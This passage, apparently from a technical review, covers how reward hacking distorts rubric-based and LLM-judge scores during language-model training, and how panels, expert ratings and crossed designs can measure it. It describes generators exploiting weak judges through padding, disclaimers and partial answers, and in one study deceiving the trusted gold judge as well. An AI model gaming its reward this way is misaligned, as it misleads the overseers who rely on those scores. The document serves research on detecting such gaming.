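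In this experiment the gold standard was correct by definition, because the small models were learning to predict the large model's choices. A medical run aims to produce answers that doctors would approve, and a stronger model used to check it may be wrong about which answers those are. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models' judgments are substantially correlated. They also thought their generators were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that more capable ones might break the pattern.

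### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The same rise and fall occurs with rubrics. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell by almost 22 points from its peak near step 200.

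Yang and colleagues mainly tested a remedy that leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. Late in the science run, Claude's score averaged 57.4% when about half of the criteria were left out and 50.4% when none were. But the peaks were much closer, at 69.8% and 67.5%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have gained about 17 points over its late average, more than twice the remedy's gain of 7 points. The highest of 30 noisy measurements slightly overstates the true peak, but the difference is large enough to show how useful the periodic check was.

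Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results every 25 steps on 300 test questions in each field. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject.

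| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly accepted a criterion, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

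In the runs with the weak judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together. Across all four runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one.

The rates for the weak judge were already high at the first measurement. In science, the panel rejected 63% of the first new credits, mostly because the judge was inaccurate, and training added only 12 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one generator in each of the four settings, so nobody knows how much the increase would vary between runs.

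They also tested the medical generators on 1,000 questions from the full HealthBench, which was not used in training. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of the earlier gain. Under the strong judge, the score ended at 0.316, still near its peak. The decline under the weak judge was therefore not limited to the training rubrics. But HealthBench's physicians only supplied the criteria, and GPT-4.1 did the grading, so this check could miss any weakness that AI judges share. The panel also used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could not penalise faults that the rubrics left out.

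### Is the panel better than the judge it checks?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked criteria as met or not met for 100 questions in each field. That gave about 3,200 expert decisions per field. The figures are macro-F1 scores:

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| Strong training judge | 0.802 | 0.801 |
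| The three panel models, each alone | 0.797 to 0.809 | 0.794 to 0.813 |
| Rejection by all three panel models | 0.805 | 0.803 |

The panel agreed with experts more closely than the weak judge did, which supports the main finding about the weak judge. But it agreed with them no more closely than the strong judge did. When the panel rejects a fifth of the strong judge's new credits, experts might well accept many of the rejected credits, so the rates of 15% to 28% are not established error rates.

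The comparison shows that the panel can grade ordinary answers about as well as other strong models can. It also leaves open whether the exploitation rates are lower bounds, because that depends on how often experts agree with a unanimous rejection, and macro-F1 combines this with how many faults the panel misses. The experts had also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by a generator trained to get high scores from a judge.

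Adding more models to a panel helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If judges make mistakes on the same items, their votes partly repeat each other. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

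$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes, and no panel of any size could exceed 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. The exact correlation may not apply to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, because Kohli's models are older and judged sentence pairs rather than medical answers. The result is still a good reason not to treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

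### A signal from the generator's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. A generator usually writes better answers when it can read the rubric. If training works as intended, the generator should come to write similar answers without seeing the rubric, and its own probabilities reveal whether this is happening. The calculation at each checkpoint has four steps:

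1. Give the generator a question together with its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. For each answer, take the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to every token (a word or part of a word) when it has both the question and the rubric, and average these over the answer. Call the result $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$.
3. Repeat the calculation for the same answer with only the question in the prompt. Call this $\ell^{\text{question}}$.
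4. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the difference over all ten answers to all 300 questions.

In symbols, with $N$ questions and $K$ answers to each,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum\left(\ell^{\text{question}} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}\right).$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 with the rubric, and 0.4 and 0.5 without it. The average logarithms are about −0.46 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, and subtracting the first from the second gives about −0.35. The average difference is normally negative because the generator wrote the answers with access to the rubric. As the generator learns to write such answers without the rubric, the difference moves towards zero.

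In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score. The timing of the peaks is more convincing, because two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate well anyway. In every run, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In both runs with the weak judge, the measure stalled or reversed partway through, while the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint and so gave no reason to stop.

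The difference could also approach zero because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the runs with the weak judge. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above its scores for answers written without the rubric. Longer answers don't explain the results either. Medical answers grew more under the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times), but the measure stalled under the weak judge.

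The benefit in these experiments was small. For three medical generators trained with the weak judge, stopping at the measure's peak gave a score at most 0.13% below the panel's best. Stopping where the training judge's score was highest gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below it, so the panel's scores had barely fallen by then. A developer can use the measure to decide when to stop, but not to calculate the distortion in points. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it against the panel, not experts, so it cannot make up for anything the panel misses.

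### When the generator deceives the stand-in

A generator that learns to fool the stand-in as well as the training judge would pass all the checks described so far. This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, one model, the gold judge, defined quality. It was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and it scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9.

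Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. Some other reasoning judges were trained only with reinforcement learning, without the gold judge's reasoning. Each judge then provided the reward for training generators. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how the gold judge rated the generators trained with that judge.

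| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Generators, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.897 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.859 | high scores |
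| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.893 | high scores |

Generators exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed gold scores to peak higher, but did not prevent it. Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement in the table, 0.897, led to reward hacking, while one with 0.859 did not seem to.

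Generators trained on judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning got high scores by deceiving the gold judge. Liu and colleagues found this by reading the outputs. The scores alone made the runs look successful, because those from the training judge and the gold judge were both high and rose together. One generator used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They added rules against this strategy to the gold judge's instructions, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

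One of these generators, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also did well on a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. The benchmark also uses different requests and compares answers in pairs, so changing the judge, requests and scoring method did not reveal the deception. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this does not show that the generator would have fooled a panel of judges from several companies. The generators based on two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

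One possible reason that only some judges led to this result is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so the same tricks deceive both. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone fit this explanation, because their generators learned tricks that the gold judge did not reward. However, the imitating judges also agreed slightly better with the gold judge, and may just have been harder to fool in cruder ways. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

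The effect on measurement is easy to calculate. Let $G_t$ be the stand-in's average score at step $t$. The real distortion then has two parts:

$$(J_t - J_0) - (H_t - H_0) = \big[(J_t - J_0) - (G_t - G_0)\big] + \big[(G_t - G_0) - (H_t - H_0)\big].$$

The first part is the distortion the developer measures with the stand-in. The second is the stand-in's own distortion, which only expert ratings can reveal. Suppose the training judge's average rises from 4 to 9 and the stand-in's from 4 to 8.5, while the experts' average would have fallen from 4 to 2. The measured distortion is 0.5, but the real one is 7. Grading more outputs with the stand-in would only make the 0.5 figure more precise. In the terms Wang and colleagues use, the same bias has grown in both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes that bias from the measurement.

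*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, lists hacking of the trusted judge itself as an open problem. Liu and colleagues' runs contained two warning signs. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, and a small model outranked far more capable ones. Neither proves deception, since a model can also make real progress suddenly, but either is a good reason to read the outputs.

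### What experts found after rubric training

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubric scores to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, then had human experts judge it. Another model had extracted the research goals and rubrics from published papers. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3 model graded the plans during training. Grading was easier than writing because the grader was given the rubric and the model being trained was not.

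During development, Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a stand-in for the experts. Its scores began to diverge from the training judge's around step 120, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The researchers therefore chose the generator from step 100 for their main tests.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare its plans with those of the original model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans and had 45 minutes to do it, which comes to 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original. The results were less favourable on some specific questions:

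| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan meets the stated requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which plan would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which plan is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which plan is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which plan is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The last row shows a rare case in which experts could confirm a problem that a stand-in had detected. During training, the training judge's scores for efficient use of money and effort rose, while Claude's fell. The experts also found the trained model's plans needlessly complex. A developer who relied on the training judge would have believed that efficiency was improving too, and one who asked the experts only for an overall preference would have missed the problem.

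The AI judges were much less reliable on individual plans. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts' consensus only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.297). The experts often disagreed too, and all three preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. Averages over many plans are still informative, but a jury this unreliable shouldn't decide whether a particular plan is good.

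The experts rated plans only from the start of training and from step 100. Their ratings show that training up to step 100 improved the plans, but not whether quality fell after step 120, as Claude's scores suggested, or whether stopping at step 100 was necessary. Goel and colleagues point out that developers training a frontier model would need experts for the earlier checks too, since no stronger model exists to stand in for them.

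### A workable routine

No single check is reliable enough, but combining several can keep the cost manageable. The developer first sets aside a few hundred prompts that training will not use, then saves the generator's answers to them at every checkpoint.

**A panel of models from several companies** scores these answers every 20 to 50 steps, alongside the training judge. The panel should exclude the training judge, the generator and other models from their families. Each member's scores should be plotted separately, not just averaged, because one member may detect a flaw that the others miss. With 300 questions and 20 checkpoints, each member grades 6,000 answers, compared with the million or so that the training judge grades in a run like Mahmoud and colleagues'. If each of three members costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, the panel adds about a third to the judging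 bill.

At least one strong model should stay out of the panel until the final evaluation. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to compare training methods and pick a checkpoint, and later included it in the jury for their automatic evaluations. Choosing methods and checkpoints by one judge's scores favours whatever that judge overrates, so its final scores aren't fully independent. This optimisation pressure is mild, but it's easy to avoid.

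Someone reads complete outputs from several checkpoints before seeing any scores. Part of the sample should be random, and the rest should be outputs with very high scores or a sudden improvement. A random sample of 100 is enough to find common tricks. If a generator uses a trick in 5% of its outputs, the chance that the sample misses it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a trick in 1% of outputs, the chance is 37%, so high-scoring outputs should be checked separately. The reader doesn't always have to be an expert. Someone without medical training can notice that an answer avoids the question, though probably not that it recommends the wrong dose.

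**Experts rate the answers from a few checkpoints**, under the same blind conditions as in other rating studies. The most useful checkpoints are the first one, the one where the panel's score peaks, and the last one. If the scores suddenly start rising faster, experts should also rate a checkpoint from after the jump. Even if nobody plans to use the last checkpoint, rating it shows whether the panel can detect a decline. For rubrics with yes-or-no criteria, researchers can also use the experts' verdicts to calculate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, which Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report.

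The developer can then compare the panel with the experts at each of these checkpoints. Suppose the panel's average is 0.4 points above the experts' at the start, 0.5 points above at the peak, and 1.6 points above at the end. The gap barely changes between the start and the peak, so the panel and the experts show nearly the same improvement. From the peak to the end, the panel misses 1.1 points of decline. Between rated checkpoints, the developer can only assume that the panel's error changed gradually.

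The direction in which the three sets of scores move after the start suggests what to do next:

| Training judge | Panel | Experts | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | real improvement, perhaps with some distortion | calculate the distortion from the experts' averages |
| up | down | down | reward hacking that the panel can detect | go back to an earlier checkpoint |
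| up | up | level or down | reward hacking that also fools the panel | stop relying on the panel for this run |
| up | down | up | the panel is wrong, or the experts are being misled | give new experts more time and reference material |

A panel can reduce the number of expert ratings a study needs, but only to a limited extent. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A developer who can afford experts for only two checkpoints should have them rate the first one and the one intended for release. Those ratings are enough to calculate the distortion at release, but not to tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better.

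## Telling a misapplied rubric from an incomplete one

The distortion measures how far a judge's scores have drifted from the experts', but a developer can't tell from it what to repair. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes: the judge may misapply the rubric by crediting criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer must say ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. If the judge passes an answer that never says this, it has misapplied the rubric. If an answer does say this but also recommends a dangerous dose, the judge is following the rubric when it gives full marks, and the rubric is incomplete. A more accurate judge would catch the first error but would still give the second answer full marks.

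### The same rubric with a better grader

A developer can find out whether a judge misapplies a rubric by having a more reliable grader score the same outputs with the same rubric and instructions. Only the grader changes, so any difference in the verdicts comes from how the two graders applied the criteria. Experts are the best graders for this, but Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three models.

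Counting disagreements in both directions helps because optimisation favours undeserved credit, not undeserved rejection. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical check, which used answers from before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly accepted a criterion and 6.8% wrongly rejected one. After Yang and colleagues trained generators against the same judge, almost all its errors were undeserved credit. Late in their main medical run, about 40% of the time it accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse never exceeded 3.1%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and references.

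### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion and all three panel models rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples in this table are invented:

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
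|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted as the whole | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and having a kidney test | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | "If you have high blood pressure, ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Explains that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of blood pressure tablets | "Ibuprofen can interact with many medicines." |

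In most of the compound cases, as in the example, one of two required elements was missing. Only about 3% of all cases were lists with too few items. In many of the cases of unstated content, the answer made a recommendation without the required reason.

The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar in medicine and science and for the weak and strong judges. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in general, and that the errors aren't specific to one model. However, language models did all the sorting, and the panel decided what counted as an error. A doctor might accept the answer in the second row because it clearly warns people with high blood pressure. In that case, the panel would be too literal and the training judge would be right.

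Telling the judge to be strict isn't enough. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, yet partial answers were still the most common source of undeserved credit. Splitting compound criteria is more reliable, so that the kidney test has its own line and its own weight. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a single indivisible point for each criterion. For loose matches, *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs the judge not to treat overlap in topic as fulfilling a criterion, and to score separately whether the required content is present, whether it is correct and whether the evidence supports it.

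### Rating the outputs without the rubric

To check whether the rubric is incomplete, graders compare outputs from before and after training, once using the rubric and once judging overall quality without it. If the rubric covers what matters, they should usually favour the same model both times.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical generator trained with the strong judge against the original model's answers on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both times. In 304 of these cases (70%), the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original without it. The training judge's mistakes can't explain this conflict, because the panel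 made both comparisons.

Without the rubric, the graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

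A stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 points with the strong one.

### Criteria that reward presence and criteria that penalise faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward too much and penalise too little. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, made up 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead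 or ramble.

Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph may earn credit and seldom loses any. The trained model's answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but avoided slightly fewer of the listed faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The biggest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

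Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts at eight checkpoints. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Avoiding the listed faults was unrelated to length. They call this evidence correlational, and many things change together during training. The answers may have grown longer for another reason, such as a training judge that overrates long answers, and met more criteria as a result.

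HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. Faults carry 22.5% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics, and the two comparisons conflicted in the same way on only 33% of prompts. But the trained model also wrote much shorter answers to HealthBench's questions, so the rubrics' better balance may not explain the lower rate of conflict.

To show that the imbalance is the cause, researchers have to change the reward and train again. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did this with the same generator and medical training questions, but a different training judge. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, without a rubric:

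| Reward during training | Trained model preferred, medical test questions | Trained model preferred, HealthBench | Average length in characters, medical test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria that penalise faults | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two added criteria, against unnecessary and incorrect content | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

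Increasing the weight on faults made little difference, which is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, unless the increase was too small. A likely problem is that an answer can fail a yes-or-no criterion only once, so false statements after the first don't lower the score further.

*Precision* avoids this problem. A grader splits the answer into units of about a sentence and calculates $P$, the share of units that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric. If $R$ is the ordinary rubric score, the reward is

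$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A rubric score of 0.6 and a precision of 0.25 give a reward of about 0.35. Removing padding until precision reaches 0.5 raises the reward to about 0.55, even though the answer meets no additional criteria. The results suggest that the ordinary reward had no penalty for each unnecessary or false sentence, and that adding a few criteria could not create one.

### When the graders prefer short answers

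All these results depend on language models recognising the better answer without a rubric. The models may instead favour short answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions encourage this. The graders had to rate conciseness and were told that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual correctness scale was based on the number of false claims, so a longer answer could score below a shorter one with the same share of false claims. In effect, the graders had a second, more general rubric that penalised faults that the original one had left out.

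Changing the judge's instructions can reverse which model it prefers. In another of Ryu and colleagues' runs, the trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the original model's. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model on 20.7% of prompts under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, but on 88.6% under instructions from another study. Ryu and colleagues did not repeat this check for the model trained on the ordinary rubric score, so we don't know whether that model would still lose under different instructions.

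A grader's preferences can also hide reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for self-praise, and its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But its score barely changed (10.3 before, 10.5 after) on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of their models learned tricks that happened to suit that benchmark's grader.

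Any careful reader would object to some faults, though, whatever their taste. Ryu and colleagues print two answers with such faults, both by models trained on the ordinary rubric score. One, to a question about coughs and allergies, signs off as "Qwen" three times and each time starts another section, repeating much of the same advice. The other correctly calculates the work done by a force around a circle as 2π, then adds a "verification" that wrongly claims the force is conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle, but the answer keeps 2π. Two chosen examples can't show how common such faults are.

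Experts and models may identify the same fault but weigh it differently. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts found the trained model's research plans needlessly complex but still preferred them overall. Doctors might likewise prefer a longer medical answer for its extra information, or reject it because a patient would miss the important warning.

### Why experts should rate both ways

An overall comparison by experts would show whether the trained model's answers are better than the original model's, regardless of which a language model prefers. But if experts preferred the original model, that result would not show whether the judge or the rubric had failed, so experts also need to compare the answers using the rubric.

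Let $p_J$ be the share of prompts on which the judge, using the rubric, prefers the trained model to the original. Let $p_R$ be the same share for experts using the rubric, and $p_O$ the share for experts rating overall quality. Then

$$p_J - p_O = (p_J - p_R) + (p_R - p_O).$$

The first bracket measures how far the judge departs from the experts in applying the rubric. The second measures how far the rubric departs from the experts' own view of quality. Three fictional training runs show why both are necessary:

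| | Judge, with rubric | Experts, with rubric | Experts, overall | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 85% | 50% | 50% | misapplied rubric |
| Run B | 85% | 85% | 30% | incomplete rubric |
| Run C | 85% | 65% | 40% | both |

The judge's results are identical in all three runs, but the fixes differ. Run A needs a better judge or clearer criteria. A better judge would not help in run B, because the experts agree with the judge about the rubric, so the developer has to change the reward or add what the rubric lacks.

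It is useful to have experts mark false statements and unnecessary passages as well as rate overall quality. If they prefer the original model's answers, these marks help show whether the reason is errors, padding or something else.

Many studies give experts only the judge's rubric, which makes their scores comparable to the judge's but leaves $p_O$ unmeasured. If run B were tested this way, the judge and the experts would agree perfectly, and the developer would find no distortion even though experts prefer the original model's answers on 70% of prompts. Hiring more experts, or more careful ones, would give the same result. The essay study has the same limitation because its raters also scored by the judge's rubric.

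A developer can find some omissions before training begins. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests whether a rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected. A rubric that fails this test is a poor target for training, but one that passes may still be incomplete. Faults that are rare in ordinary reports can become common once a generator learns that the rubric doesn't penalize them, so the overall comparison has to include answers from the trained model.

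## Comparing one model generation with another

Suppose a developer measured a distortion of 2.0 points for last year's model and finds only 1.2 for this year's. The newer model may exploit the judge less, but the developer may also have upgraded the judge, rewritten the rubric or hired different experts. Any of these can change the distortion even if the two models behave the same way. In the essay study, Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 as both generator and judge, so the two changed together.

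### Crossing generators with judges

A *crossed design* pairs each generator with each judge. With two generations, this takes four experiments, each with its own optimisation and its own expert ratings. The distortions in this table are invented:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| New generator | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Each comparison between cells answers a different question:

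| Question | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new generator distort the old judge's scores more? | 2.0 → 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Does it distort the new judge's scores more? | 0.9 → 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Does the new judge help with the old generator? | 2.0 → 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Does it help with the new generator? | 2.6 → 1.2 | −1.4 |
| What happens when the developer upgrades both? | 2.0 → 1.2 | −0.8 |

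In this example, the new generator causes more distortion with either judge, adding 0.45 points on average. The new judge removes 1.25 points on average across the two generators. A developer who upgraded both models would see only the last row and might wrongly conclude that newer generators exploit judges less. The last row is still the right comparison for someone who only wants to know whether the new combination is better than the old one.

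The design needs four sets of outputs because the judge influences what the generator writes. A simpler version saves the outputs from two runs and has both judges score all of them. This shows how the new judge would score the old outputs, but not what a generator would write if it were optimised for the new judge. Wang had a Llama judge rescore wrong answers from a small generator trained against a Qwen judge. Few of the answers that had fooled the Qwen judge also fooled the Llama judge, whose fooled fraction was 0.05. When Wang trained the same generator directly against the Llama judge, the fooled fraction levelled off at about 0.83, so rescoring alone would have greatly understated how easily the Llama judge could be exploited.

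### A crossed experiment with paper reviews

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used a crossed design to study why newer models review research papers more harshly. The models rated papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. For the same papers, 31% of human reviewers' ratings were on the accept side, so Opus 4.6 was much more generous than the human reviewers and Opus 5.5 was much harsher. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on only one paper, so random variation can't explain the difference.

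A review consists of a written critique and a rating. Guo removed the ratings and recommendations from reviews by an older and a newer version, then had each version rate both critiques of every paper. This splits the change in acceptance into three parts, in percentage points:

| | Opus 4.6 → 5.5 (79 papers) | Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Hydrogen (24 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| The newer version writes the critique | −35 | −51 |
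| The newer version rates the same critique | +14 | +1 |
| A version's own review differs from its rating of its own critique | −30 | −21 |
| Total | −51 | −71 |

The newer Opus version gave the same critique a higher rating than the older one did, but its own critiques contained more criticism, which explains much of the drop in ratings. Even after a rewrite removed evaluative language, they listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, versus 12 in the older ones. According to a check by another AI model, the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets (83% and 87%). The lower ratings may partly reflect more thorough reading, though only experts could confirm that.

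The result also depends on what the judge can see. When the versions could read the paper as well as the critique, the newer one became the stricter rater by 14 points. A developer should therefore give the judges in a crossed experiment the same material they will have in use. Guo didn't optimise the papers for any judge, so the experiment measures how a judge's scores change between versions, but not how much distortion each version would allow.

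### Three ways a new judge can differ

Replacing a judge can change more than the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of several judges on a fixed set of research proposals and distinguished three kinds of change, each of which affects the distortion differently.

A newer judge can score proposals higher or lower overall than its predecessor. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 scored a smaller set 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4. A uniform shift affects the measured distortion only if the judge changes between the first and last drafts. For example, if a new version that scores everything 0.8 points higher judged only the last drafts, a true distortion of 0.5 points would be measured as 1.3.

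A new judge can also rank the work differently. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more generous on those they had rated highest. If a generator genuinely improved a proposal from the lowest group to the highest, Gemma 4's score would rise on average by 1.23 standard deviations more than Gemma 3's. The two judges would then give different distortions even though the generator had exploited neither, and subtracting a constant could not correct the difference.

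Finally, a new judge can stop distinguishing between good and bad work. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments remained specific to each proposal. A generator could hardly raise such a judge's average, so low distortion would not mean the judge was reliable.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on texts of known quality before a new judge goes into use:

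1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good texts from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the two versions' rankings differ more than two runs of the same version do, keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one.
3. If only the level has moved, adjust the scores.

The researchers set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data and tested them on only two more pairs of models, so a developer should treat borderline results with caution.

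A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive MiniMax models on four sets of answers that people had already judged. No release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. The newest still changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

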